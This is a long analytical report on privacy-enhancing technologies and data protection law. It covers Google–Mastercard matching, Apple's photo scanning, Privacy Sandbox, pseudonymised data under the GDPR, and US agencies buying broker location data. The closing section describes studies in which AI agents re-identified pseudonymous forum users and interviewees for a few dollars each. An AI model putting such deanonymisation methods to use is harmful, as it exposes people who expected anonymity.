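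Google said that the data was encrypted and aggregated, that it contained no identifiable card details, and that people had consented to its use, according to Privacy International's *Google links offline sales with online advertising spend*. Mastercard denied providing any individual transactions. If they were right, EPIC was wrong to claim that Google was collecting billions of transactions containing personal information. Outsiders couldn't tell because of Google's secrecy, but the claim of consent is weak either way. People could opt out through a Google setting called "Web and App Activity", but cardholders who had never heard of the deal had no reason to look for it. Some Google staff objected that there was no more obvious way to opt out, according to Bloomberg's report as quoted in The Loop's *Google and Mastercard cut a secret ad deal to track retail sales* (2018).

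Google was still running the programme in May 2018, when Rotenberg and Lester (2018) asked the commission again to stop it, writing for EPIC in *In the Matter of Google, Inc. Purchase Tracking*. The companies did not need a regulator's permission to continue, and almost a year after the first complaint EPIC was still waiting for the commission to act.

This case supports the critics' claim that PETs can extend surveillance, since Google could now measure the effect of its adverts on purchases in physical shops. It gives less support to the claim that PETs get around the law, because the United States had no general federal privacy law to get around. Yew and colleagues themselves write that security and economic concerns might have prevented such matches in the past. Neither company wanted to hand its customer data to the other. Encryption let them match the data without having to trust each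 other, and the cardholders had no part in the arrangement.

### Apple's search for abuse images

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among the photographs people uploaded to iCloud, its storage service. Many cloud companies already scanned photographs on their own servers, where they could read them. Apple wanted to find the illegal images without seeing anyone's other photographs, so it split the work between the phone and the server:

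1. The phone computed a *NeuralHash* for each photograph, a short code that was meant to stay the same if someone resized the picture or edited it slightly.
2. It used private set intersection to compare the code with those of images known to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organization. The phone did not learn whether there was a match.
3. It uploaded the photograph with an encrypted voucher, which held a low-resolution copy and one piece of a key. Apple could get at the piece only if the photograph matched.
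4. After about 30 matches Apple would have enough pieces to rebuild the key, open the matching vouchers and have an employee check the copies.

The last step relies on *threshold secret sharing*. Suppose the threshold is two matches and the key is the number 7. The phone picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and puts a different point on that line in each voucher. The first voucher holds (1, 10) and the second holds (2, 13). One point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Two points determine the line, which rises by 3 each time *x* increases by 1 and so crosses the axis at 10 − 3 = 7. For a threshold of 30, the phone uses a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

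Apple would therefore have learned nothing about the content of photographs that didn't match, or of any photographs in an account with only a few matches. Critics worried that someone could design a harmless picture to trigger a match, or alter an illegal one to avoid it. They also worried that a government could demand that Apple search for something else. The cryptography would work equally well on a list of protest posters, and because the phone received the list only in scrambled form, its owner could not check what was on it. Apple said it would use only images that child-safety organizations in at least two countries had listed. That was a sensible safeguard, but it was a company policy, which a new law could override.

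Murphy and Shrishak conclude that Apple's system achieved the goals Apple set for it, but that Apple ignored states that might use it against political opponents when setting those goals. Apple paused the plan after about a month, consulted experts, and dropped it in December 2022. Its director of user privacy later wrote that the system was not "practically possible to implement without ultimately imperilling the security and privacy" of Apple's users.

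The plan doesn't fit the argument of Yew and colleagues well, because it did not depend on taking data outside privacy law. It illustrates a broader worry that people may accept a search of their own phones because it is supposed to reveal so little. Murphy and Shrishak expect similar proposals to return. The EU governments' position of November 2025 would permanently allow companies to scan for abuse images, but would not require them to.

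### Google's Privacy Sandbox

A *third-party cookie* is a small file that an advertising company's code leaves in a person's browser. The company can read it on every site that carries its code, and can join those visits into a browsing history. In 2019 Google began work on replacements for these cookies in its Chrome browser, under the name Privacy Sandbox. One of the main ones, Topics, kept the history in the browser and disclosed only a few broad interests:

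1. Each week Chrome picked the five topics that best fitted the sites a person had visited, such as fitness or travel.
2. When a site's advertising company asked, Chrome gave it one topic from each of the last three weeks.
3. In 5% of cases Chrome replaced the topic with a random one, so that nobody could be certain the interest was real.

Topics relied on local processing and noise more than on cryptography, but it added little noise. If fitness was one of Ruth's five topics, an advertising company with code on most sites had about a 19% chance of receiving it for a given week (95% divided by five). If it wasn't, the chance was about 1 in 9,400 (5% divided by the 469 topics in the later version). The company was therefore nearly 1,800 times as likely to receive "fitness" if it was one of her five. In differential privacy terms, that is an ε of about 7.5 for one topic in one week.

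Murphy and Shrishak report warnings that Topics had security flaws and did too little to reduce privacy risks. Their main objection is that, even with better noise, Topics would still have observed what people did and predicted what they would respond to. They therefore think it reasonable to call it *privacy washing*, the use of a privacy label to make continued tracking and targeting look acceptable. They add that the plan would have strengthened Google's information advantage, because other advertising companies would have lost the use of cookies while Google still knew what its users searched for and watched on YouTube. Britain's competition authority investigated the plan.

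Google gave up on removing third-party cookies from Chrome in 2024 and 2025. In October 2025, it retired Topics and many of the other tools because too few companies had adopted them. Advertisers had little reason to settle for three vague interests while cookies still gave them a browsing history.

### When coded records count as personal data in Europe

European law offers a better test of whether PETs can take data outside legal protection. The GDPR covers information about a person if someone could identify that person by means they are reasonably likely to use. *Pseudonymised* data replaces names with codes, and whoever made the codes keeps the key separately. If Ruth's hospital sends coded records to an AI company and keeps the key, the hospital can still identify Ruth but the company may not be able to, so it is unclear whether the company holds personal data.

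The EU's highest court considered this in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen explains, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Several people complained that the board had never told them it would share their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower court annulled its decision.

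The higher court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), gives its reasoning:

- A comment that expresses a personal opinion relates to its author, because an opinion is closely linked to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data is not personal data "in all cases and for every person". If the codes really prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data may not be personal for that recipient.
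- The board still had to tell people about the transfer. That duty arose when it collected their comments, and depended on whether the board could identify them, not on whether Deloitte could.

Ruth's hospital would therefore have to tell her about the AI company, but the company might have no duties to her, not even to answer if she asked what data it held. So the critics' second step has a basis in European law, though the organization that collects the data still has its duties.

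AI could also bring data back under privacy law, because a recipient that had no realistic way to identify people five years ago may have one now. The content of a comment can reveal who wrote it even when a code replaces the name, and Lermen and colleagues used AI models to identify pseudonymous writers for a few dollars each.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative approach into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Information would not count as personal data for an organization that could not reasonably identify the person it relates to (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organizations.

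The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, supports the change, arguing in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the legal test should be whether the organization holding the data can realistically identify someone. This test has practical advantages, because a laboratory that has coded samples but no key can't easily answer Ruth's request for her data and would have to find out who she was to try.

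Europe's data protection regulators oppose the proposed change to the definition of personal data. In a joint opinion quoted by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, they said the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They also objected to letting the European Commission decide what falls outside the definition, since that would determine the scope of the whole law. The European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

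National governments have sided with the regulators. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed to keep the present definition and add wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments had opposed the Commission's version since February. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Even if the Council prevails, the court's ruling will still matter because it interprets the current law.

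### Harm to people nobody has identified

Murphy and Shrishak fear that a narrower definition would leave even more *group harms* outside the law. These harms come from decisions about a category of people and don't require identifying any individual. Suppose a lender and a supermarket compare their records under encryption and find that people in one district run short of money in the last week of the month. The lender then shows adverts for expensive loans to everyone in that district, even though it has never seen any resident's shopping records and its results contain no personal data.

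The GDPR's rights to see and correct data about oneself don't help much here, because the lender's finding is about the district and may well be accurate. Differential privacy doesn't help either, just as it didn't help Dwork's smoker. Yew and colleagues argue that engineers usually treat a useful result as a benefit to weigh against privacy, but that when the purpose is to target people, a more useful result can itself be the intrusion.

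### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of PETs can point to good uses of the same methods. In a study that began in 2013 and has run several times since, employers in Boston used secure multi-party computation to measure wage gaps by race and gender without showing each other their wage data. Everyone knew in advance which data the study would use and exactly what it would calculate, and contributing data was voluntary. A later study used similar methods to examine workplace culture across 54 museums.

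The Boston study shows that secure computation is not inherently a tool of surveillance, and neither group of critics claims that it is. Qin has worked on the study herself, and she and her co-authors present it as a model of good practice. It was acceptable because it had a stated purpose, a fixed calculation and voluntary contributions. The organizers chose these conditions, and the cryptography would have worked without them, as it did for Google. Even in Boston, the contributors were employers, so their consent was not the same as each employee's.

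Another reply is that legal exemptions are at fault, not the tools. Yew and colleagues agree, so this reply doesn't dispute their objection. They suggest that an organization should get the benefit of an exemption for anonymous data only if it accepts a duty to everyone its system affects, including people whose data it never held. They also borrow an idea from patent law, under which a product that does the same thing in the same way with the same result can infringe a patent even if it avoids the patent's exact wording. A court could similarly ask whether a privacy-preserving design actually protects people, given what the system is for. Engineers could build in limits on which calculations a system will run, how often and for how long.

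Changing the exemptions would help most in cases like the coded hospital records. It would not have settled the dispute over Apple's plan, where critics feared what governments might demand. It also would not answer Murphy and Shrishak's complaint that only a few companies can afford to run advanced PETs on a large scale, and that those companies also control the phones and browsers everyone else depends on.

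The most practical reply is that without PETs, companies would pool the same data unencrypted, but whether they would depends on the case. Google and Mastercard negotiated for years, and Google built new encryption before it launched the tool. If neither would have handed over readable records, the alternative to an encrypted match was probably no match, and the reply fails. Apple could have scanned readable photographs on its servers, as its competitors did. Instead, on the day it dropped its plan, it announced optional end-to-end encryption for photographs in iCloud.

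The reply is strongest for Privacy Sandbox. Murphy and Shrishak are right that its Topics feature would have continued behavioural advertising under a flattering name. But Topics would also have shown advertisers much less than third-party cookies do, and Google withdrew it while keeping the cookies.

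## The case for prohibiting the conduct, and the case against a ban

Google could keep third-party cookies in Chrome because no US federal law forbids the tracking they make possible. Advocates of prohibition want such laws. They argue that restricting what people may do with data would protect much that no technical tool can, including Ruth Kessel's public forum posts, the location history already sold and the agent's guess that she is trying to have a child. A statute that barred employers from investigating applicants' family plans would cover all of these, whether the recruiter used an AI agent or hired a detective.

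Such a statute would also protect people who use no privacy tools. Ruth would not have to know that data brokers exist, or persuade her sister to change messaging apps.

A law can also distinguish between uses. Encryption blocks everyone who lacks the key, so a hospital that encrypts Ruth's record shuts out an emergency doctor in another city along with the recruiter. A law can allow the doctor access and deny it to the recruiter. It can also permit a study of dangerous drug interactions but forbid an insurer to use the same records to set premiums, a use that neither secure computation nor added noise would prevent.

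Prohibition might also reduce the supply of data, since brokers collect it because customers pay for it. But a ban on government purchases alone would have a limited effect. Resch's *Surveillance for Sale*, a legal article on the trade, reports that the known federal contracts for location data and similar tools total tens of millions of dollars. Advertisers spend far more, and apps would keep collecting data for them.

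### Three existing laws

How much a prohibition protects people depends on its wording, and the main European and US laws differ widely in whom they bind.

| Law | Who is bound | What it forbids | Main exemptions | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, purpose limitation | Companies and most public bodies that handle personal data in the EU, and foreign ones that sell to people there or monitor them | Using data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose of collecting it | National security; private household use; police work, which has its own EU directive | Regulators can fine; individuals can complain, sue and claim compensation |
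| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | A list of specific practices | Systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes | Regulators can fine; individuals can complain, but the Act gives them no right to compensation |
| US Privacy Act | Federal agencies | Disclosing a person's record without written consent | A dozen exceptions, plus files that the CIA and law-enforcement agencies may exempt | US citizens and permanent residents can sue the agency |

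### Purpose limitation in the GDPR

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, an organization must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way that is incompatible with them. Article 6 lists what to consider when someone proposes a new purpose:

- how closely it is related to the original one
- the setting in which the organization collected the data, including its relationship with the person
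- how sensitive the data is
- what the new use could do to the person
- whether there are safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation

The new purpose does not have to pass this test if the person consents or a suitable law provides for it. Scientific research and official statistics count as compatible if there are safeguards.

Ruth's weather app collected her location to show her a forecast. Selling that location to a broker whose customers screen job applicants is almost unrelated to that purpose, so if she lived in the EU, the app would need her consent to sell it, and a line buried in its terms would not be enough.

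The recruiter would need its own legal ground for gathering what others had published. It would also have to tell Ruth, normally within a month, what kinds of data it had obtained and where they came from, so she would at least know that the file existed. Under the stricter rule in Article 9, organizations may not use data about health, religion, political opinions or sex life without one of ten listed justifications. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that this rule also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from ordinary ones. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that would have put the name of an official's partner online, revealing the official's sexual orientation. On that reasoning, the agent's guess about the fertility clinic would be health data, even though no source states it.

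Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The main weakness is that organizations write their own purposes and have an incentive to write them broadly. European regulators warned in 2013 that phrases such as "improving users' experience" are usually too vague, but somebody has to notice such a phrase and challenge it.

### The practices banned by the EU's AI Act

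The AI Act names particular uses of AI and forbids them. Several of the bans in Article 5, which have applied since February 2025, concern profiling:

- building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or from personality traits
- scoring people on their behaviour or personality over time, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting
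- using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, to deduce someone's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons

The Act also limits live face recognition by police in public places to a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child or stopping an imminent attack. Police normally need advance approval from a court or an independent authority. Fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

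These bans don't cover most of what Ruth's recruiter did. Article 5 prohibits a system that guesses a woman's religion from a photograph of her face, but does not mention one that guesses it from her forum posts. The ban on scoring comes closest to covering it, because race results and visits to a clinic have little to do with a job in a pharmacy, but a court might decide that one report on one applicant isn't a score. The GDPR would apply either way.

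The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it extends to a private contractor working for an intelligence service. A police force that used the same software to investigate burglaries would have to follow the Act. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* points out that most international agreements contain a national security exception, so Europe is not unusual. But the exclusion means that the Act often does not cover the adversary with the most data.

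### The US Privacy Act and its matching rules

Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974, when federal agencies were moving paper files onto computers. The Act covers a group of records only if an agency retrieves them by name, number or some other personal identifier, so a file that staff search only by subject or place is outside the Act, even if it is full of names. This exclusion matters more now that AI lets an analyst start a search with an opinion instead of a name.

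The broadest of the dozen exceptions is for a "routine use", meaning one compatible with the purpose of collecting the record. Each agency defines its own routine uses and publishes them in the Federal Register. Another provision bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, for example by joining a protest, unless a statute or the person authorizes the record or it is for authorized law enforcement.

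Someone who sues for damages must show that the agency broke the Act intentionally or wilfully and caused an actual loss. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that distress alone does not count as actual loss. If an official leaked Ruth's medical file and she was humiliated but lost no money, she would get no damages.

Congress added rules on *computer matching* in 1988, and they are the part of American law that deals most directly with linking records. Before two agencies compare their files by computer:

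1. They sign an agreement stating the purpose, the legal authority, the savings they expect and when they will destroy the data.
2. A data integrity board at each federal agency approves the agreement, which lasts no more than 18 months and can run for one more year if renewed.
3. If the computer finds a match, the agency checks it independently before acting on it.
4. The agency notifies the person and normally allows 30 days for a reply before it cuts any payment.

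Ruth's recruiter took neither of the last two steps. If similar rules had applied to it, Ruth could have explained that she was driving her sister to the clinic. But the matching rules cover only comparisons for federal benefits, debts arising from those benefits, and the government's own payroll. An immigration agency that compared tax files, border crossings and a broker's location data to find people to deport would not be running a "matching program" under the Act.

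### Buying what agencies would need a warrant to demand

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and police usually satisfy it by getting a warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain historical location records from a phone company. In June 2026, the Court extended that reasoning to location histories held by Google.

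Federal agencies have instead bought such data. The Brennan Center's *Congress Must Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026), a briefing from a legal institute that wants to ban the practice, explains that government lawyers apply *Carpenter* only when the government compels a company to disclose records, not when it pays for them. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 leaves a second gap. It forbids phone and internet companies to sell sensitive customer data to the government but does not cover data brokers, which barely existed at the time. These companies can therefore sell the data to a broker, which can resell it to the FBI.

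Resch traces how a location record reaches an agent's screen:

1. A weather app may contain a piece of a broker's code, called a *software development kit*, that copies the phone's location. Alternatively, the app auctions its advertising space. The automated auction can send the phone's location and advertising number to many bidders, and they can keep the details even if they lose.
2. An aggregator, such as Gravy Analytics, combines records from many suppliers.
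3. Its subsidiary Venntel sells the data to public agencies and their contractors.
4. Another company, Babel Street, offers a search tool called Locate X. An agent draws a boundary around a place on a map, sees which phones entered it, and follows each phone backwards and forwards over weeks or months.

No judge approves any of these steps. Venntel advertised 15 billion location points a day from more than 250 million devices, or about 60 points per device, far more than needed to single out most people.

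The Brennan Center lists the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Secret Service, the border and immigration agencies and the Internal Revenue Service among the reported buyers of location data. The Defense Department bought data harvested from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users worldwide. According to Just Security, several military branches reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the contents of messages.

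In autumn 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2.3 million contract with Penlink, a Nebraska company, for tools called Tangles and Webloc. Tangles uses AI to search social media and other websites. Webloc searches phone locations. Engadget's *Don't be surprised that the FBI is buying your location data* reports that Webloc can identify the phones in an area and follow them through the day and back to their owners' homes. Together, the tools could do much of the linking that Ruth's recruiter needed an agent to do.

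ICE has defended such purchases in a two-page legal memo, which the American Civil Liberties Union obtained through a lawsuit in heavily redacted form. According to the ACLU, ICE reasoned that *Carpenter* concerned records tied to phone numbers or names, while brokers file theirs under advertising numbers. This argument is weak because Ruth's street and hospital were enough to tie such a number to her. The distinction between buying records and compelling a company to hand them over is harder to dismiss, and Resch finds no court that has ruled on it directly.

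In March 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, whether he would commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel did not commit to this. "We do purchase commercially available information," he testified, and it had produced "some valuable intelligence", as FedScoop's *Privacy advocates sound alarm on ‘data broker loophole’* (2026) reports. The Washington Times (2026) took this as confirmation that the bureau buys location data, reversing what Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. According to Lawfare, Wray had said that the bureau once used such data in a national security pilot and had no plans to do so again. An FBI spokesperson replied that Patel "did not state the FBI is purchasing Americans' location data". That is literally true, but Wyden had asked about location data and Patel did not deny that the bureau buys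 it.

### The bills that would close the gap

The three main proposals before Congress would all still let agencies get the data with a warrant, court order or subpoena, as existing law provides.

| Bill | What it would do about purchases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Stop law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying location data, protected communications data and improperly scraped data | The House passed it in 2024 and the Senate did not take it up; new versions form part of larger bills |
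| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Ban federal purchases of most personal data about Americans | Introduced in both chambers in March 2026; not passed |
| Security and Freedom Enhancement (SAFE) Act | Ban purchases of a wide range of sensitive information | Introduced in the Senate in February 2026 and again in April; not passed |

All three have supporters in both parties. Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE Act (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee, Durbin Introduce Bipartisan Protections Against Warrantless Data Searches*, 2026). One new version of the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act is part of a House bill from Andy Biggs, an Arizona Republican, that has been in committee since 5 March (BillTrack50, *Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act of 2026*, 2026).

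The other is a chapter of the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, which shows how many gaps a purchase ban has to close. It would forbid federal law-enforcement agencies to obtain personal data about Americans, or about anyone in the United States, "in exchange for anything of value". That phrase covers licence and access fees, so an agency could not avoid the ban by paying to search the data instead of buying it. Personal data includes anonymized data that someone could link to a person or a household's device by combining it with other data, so ICE's argument about advertising numbers would fail. The bill also bars an agency from receiving or searching data that it could not have bought itself, so it could not have another agency buy the data for it.

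The exceptions cover rewards for whistleblowers, background checks with written consent, an agency's own job applicants and the costs of complying with a legal demand. Agencies could also buy data that people had voluntarily made public, if the seller swore under penalty of perjury that the data was lawfully obtained. That exception would not apply to location or biometric data. An agency could buy a large foreign dataset that included data about Americans if it could not reasonably remove that data beforehand, but it would then have to find and destroy the data about Americans.

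The purchase ban would therefore stop a federal agent from buying Ruth's location history. It probably would not cover her forum posts, since she published them herself. It also does not stop an agent from reading the forum for free or having an AI model read it.

A court could not admit data bought in breach of the ban, or evidence derived from it. The chapter creates no new right to sue, but it would be part of the Stored Communications Act, which already lets people claim at least $10,000 from the United States for wilful violations. That right appears to cover violations of the chapter too. State and local police would only have to publish a yearly report of what they spent, what kinds of data they bought and roughly how many people it covered. Residents have had some success restraining local police. More than 150 places have suspended or ended contracts for Flock licence-plate cameras,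 according to *Is the Surveillance Reckoning Finally Here?* (2026), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

The bills' prospects are tied to the renewal of Section 702, the law under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American providers. The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, although existing court approvals let the collection continue until March 2027. Reformers want to make a purchase ban a condition of renewal. POGO's *FISA Reform Needs to Happen Now* argues that there is no better time to pass a ban than the renewal vote, because leaders feel they must renew the law and a separate bill would be unlikely to pass.

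Supporters of the intelligence agencies are trying to renew Section 702 before the new Congress meets in January. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups wrote to Congress on 12 November to oppose this and to ask it to stop agencies from buying data. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but leading Democrats on the intelligence committees favour early renewal, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform. If any of the three bills has not passed when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

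### When breaking the law pays

A prohibition restrains a company that fears being caught. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by screening job applicants with data that the law forbids it to use. If the fine is $50 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected penalty is $5 million, so the company gains $5 million on average by breaking the law.

In general, a breach pays whenever

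chance of detection × penalty < gain

This breach would be unprofitable only if the fine exceeded $100 million or the chance of detection exceeded 20%. If the company also had to give up its gain, being caught would cost it $60 million, an expected loss of $6 million. The breach would still be profitable unless the chance of detection exceeded about 17%.

Higher fines are easier to enact, but they can exceed what a small broker can pay, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Unlawful aggregation is unusually hard to detect because the victim sees only the result. Ruth knows that the pharmacy chain rejected her, but other employers have too, and she has no indication that this rejection was different.

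Laws can raise the odds of detection by requiring disclosure and letting individuals sue. If 10,000 rejected applicants could each claim $1,000, that would add $10 million to the $50 million fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected cost would be $6 million and the company would still profit. If the applicants' inquiries also doubled the chance of detection to 20%, the expected cost would rise to $12 million and the company would lose money on the breach. The GDPR's duty to tell people about data gathered elsewhere could therefore matter more than a larger fine if the company obeys it, but a company already breaking one rule may well break this one too.

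The calculation assumes an offender with money and a reputation to lose. A stalker with a $20 subscription may have neither, and a thief has already taken the penalty into account. Fining a government agency moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, which is why the Government Surveillance Reform Act would instead exclude evidence, to try to remove what an agency gains from a violation.

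Excluding evidence works only if the defence learns where it came from. Resch quotes published terms for Locate X that forbid customers to cite its data in court or use it to support a warrant. An agent could still use the tool to find a suspect and then build the case from other sources. The bill's ban on derived evidence would in principle cover what the agent found that way, but a defence lawyer can't object to a search they don't know about.

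### The case for letting agencies buy and analyse

Officials who defend the purchases point out that the data is already for sale. Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at the March hearing that "the keywords are commercially available". He said that if anyone else could buy the data and it helped the FBI find "a depraved child molester or savage cartel leader", he hoped the bureau was using it. He compared the data to rubbish left at the kerb, saying "You no longer have a privacy interest in it." The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that police could search such rubbish without a warrant.

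The comparison with rubbish is weak, because people know when they have thrown something away and Ruth didn't know that her weather app was selling her movements. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, likened the government's purchases to paying a landlord for the key to a tenant's flat. Cotton's broader point is better, since it does seem odd to let a hedge fund or a stalker buy a file that an investigator looking for a kidnapped child is not allowed to buy. Critics reply that the government has powers no other customer has. A car-rental company "can't send armed federal agents to bust down your door", in the words of Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. That justifies stricter rules for the government but doesn't address private sales. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that a group bought location data to track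 priests and that one was outed and forced to resign. The Brennan Center agrees that Congress should regulate the private market too, but doesn't want limits on government purchases to wait until it does.

The second argument is that analysis can identify suspects whom police can't yet name in a warrant. Investigators often know only where and when a crime happened. If someone leaves a bomb at a railway station at three in the morning, purchased location data could show which phones were nearby and where each one spent the next night. Police can't use an ordinary warrant for one person's records until they know whose records to ask for. They have sometimes obtained warrants covering every phone near a crime scene, but courts disagree about whether those are lawful.

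The Brennan Center says the bills "simply close the loophole", because agencies could still go to a judge. That is right when there is a suspect, but less convincing for bulk searches. Representative Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican who introduced the House version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act, complained that agencies were buying data "you would never get a warrant for". If so, the bill would take that capability away altogether. Davidson thinks agencies should never have had it, since such a search exposes thousands of innocent people to find one guilty person. A defender of bulk searches would say that a computer can discard the innocent people's data without anyone looking at it.

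It isn't possible to tell from public evidence how much crime the purchases solve. Patel gave no examples, and Lawfare's commentators assumed that the data was useful, writing that if it weren't yielding valuable intelligence, "we'd question the agency's competence". The Brennan Center counters that police managed with warrants until recently and that opponents have produced no evidence of harm to public safety. But secrecy about tools like Locate X conceals their successes as well as their abuses.

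Officials make more specific claims about Section 702. The government says over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, and three senior officials warned Congress in November that delaying renewal would put lives at risk. These claims are some evidence that large-scale analysis finds threats, but they concern intercepted communications and do not show what a data broker's file would add.

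The third argument against a ban is about rivals. When the House voted on the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in April 2024, the Biden White House opposed it, arguing that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data, so Americans would lose security and gain no privacy. The security warning is fair, but it doesn't follow that Americans would gain no privacy, because China cannot arrest them in their own cities or cancel their benefits. The Justice Department has since restricted sales of sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. A determined foreign service could still use a front company, though, and a ban on purchases by American agencies would not prevent that.

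A broader ban that reached private companies would face a constitutional objection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law as a restriction on speech. The law limited the sale of pharmacy records showing which medicines doctors prescribed, and the use of those records for marketing. Hughes raised a similar concern in 1993 about laws against people pooling what they know. Congress can bar federal agencies from buying certain data without raising this objection, which is one reason the pending bills start with agencies.

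### The safeguards offered instead

Most defenders of the purchases accept that there should be rules, but want agencies to apply them internally. In May 2024 the intelligence agencies published a framework for commercially available information. It calls for extra protection when a dataset is "sensitive", and lists measures an agency can take:

- limit which staff have access to the data
- require a written justification and approval for searches
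- delete information about Americans

These measures would answer some of the objections. Requiring an approved written reason for each search would discourage casual snooping and leave a record for an inspector. But as Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center explains in Just Security, each agency decides whether a dataset is sensitive. The test is whether it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a minimal amount of information that reveals their pattern of life. The framework doesn't automatically classify even location tracking as sensitive. Each agency also chooses which of the measures to adopt. And an official who approves a colleague's search usually has a stake in the investigation, unlike a judge ruling on a warrant.

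The rules for AI are less detailed. In June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew its predecessor's safeguards for AI in national security and issued a new memorandum. The memorandum requires such AI to respect civil liberties and the laws protecting Americans' privacy, but leaves the details to a later framework. The Pentagon's chief technology officer has argued that its AI contracts need no further restriction because the law and Pentagon policy already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. But the Pentagon doesn't count bulk purchases of data from brokers as mass surveillance, so that assurance doesn't cover them.

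The 2024 framework was written for intelligence agencies, and law-enforcement agencies have published nothing similar. In March, FedScoop could not determine whether the framework was still in force. When FedScoop asked the FBI who oversees its purchases and whether anyone audits them for misuse, the bureau did not answer directly.

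## Can AI infer what the tools hide?

Supporters of prohibition argue that technical tools can't protect public text such as Ruth Kessel's forum posts. Some engineers hope to protect it by removing or rewriting revealing details before publication. In 2026 several research groups tested how much AI can recover from text meant to be anonymous, and how well rewriting prevents this.

Most of them studied re-identification, but others studied *attribute inference*, in which a model guesses a fact about the writer, such as age, income or home city. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research, in which someone complained online about getting stuck at a junction while waiting to make a "hook turn". That was enough to place the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn across traffic.

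### Naming the authors of anonymous text

Lermen and colleagues tested an AI agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so its answers could be checked. A language model first summarized each user's posts and removed names, personal websites and anything else that a search would trace straight to the author. The agent, which had web access and cost $1 to $4 a profile, then tried to identify the person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, so 90% of its identifications were right. In nearly all the other cases it declined to name anyone.

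The researchers warn that these people were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous writers. They had not tried to hide, and the summaries still mentioned employers, universities and colleagues. The same agent identified only 9 of 36 Reddit users who had posted about software careers, many of whom wrote in general terms.

A better test uses text from people who expected anonymity. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published research. Lermen and colleagues believed they had identified nine of 33 scientists. Both studies had picked scientists who described their projects, which often match published papers. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched for the people behind all 1,250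 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. They may have missed some, and none of the interviewees confirmed a match. Still, 3.4% is more realistic than 67% for a mixed group, most of whom have not written about their work elsewhere.

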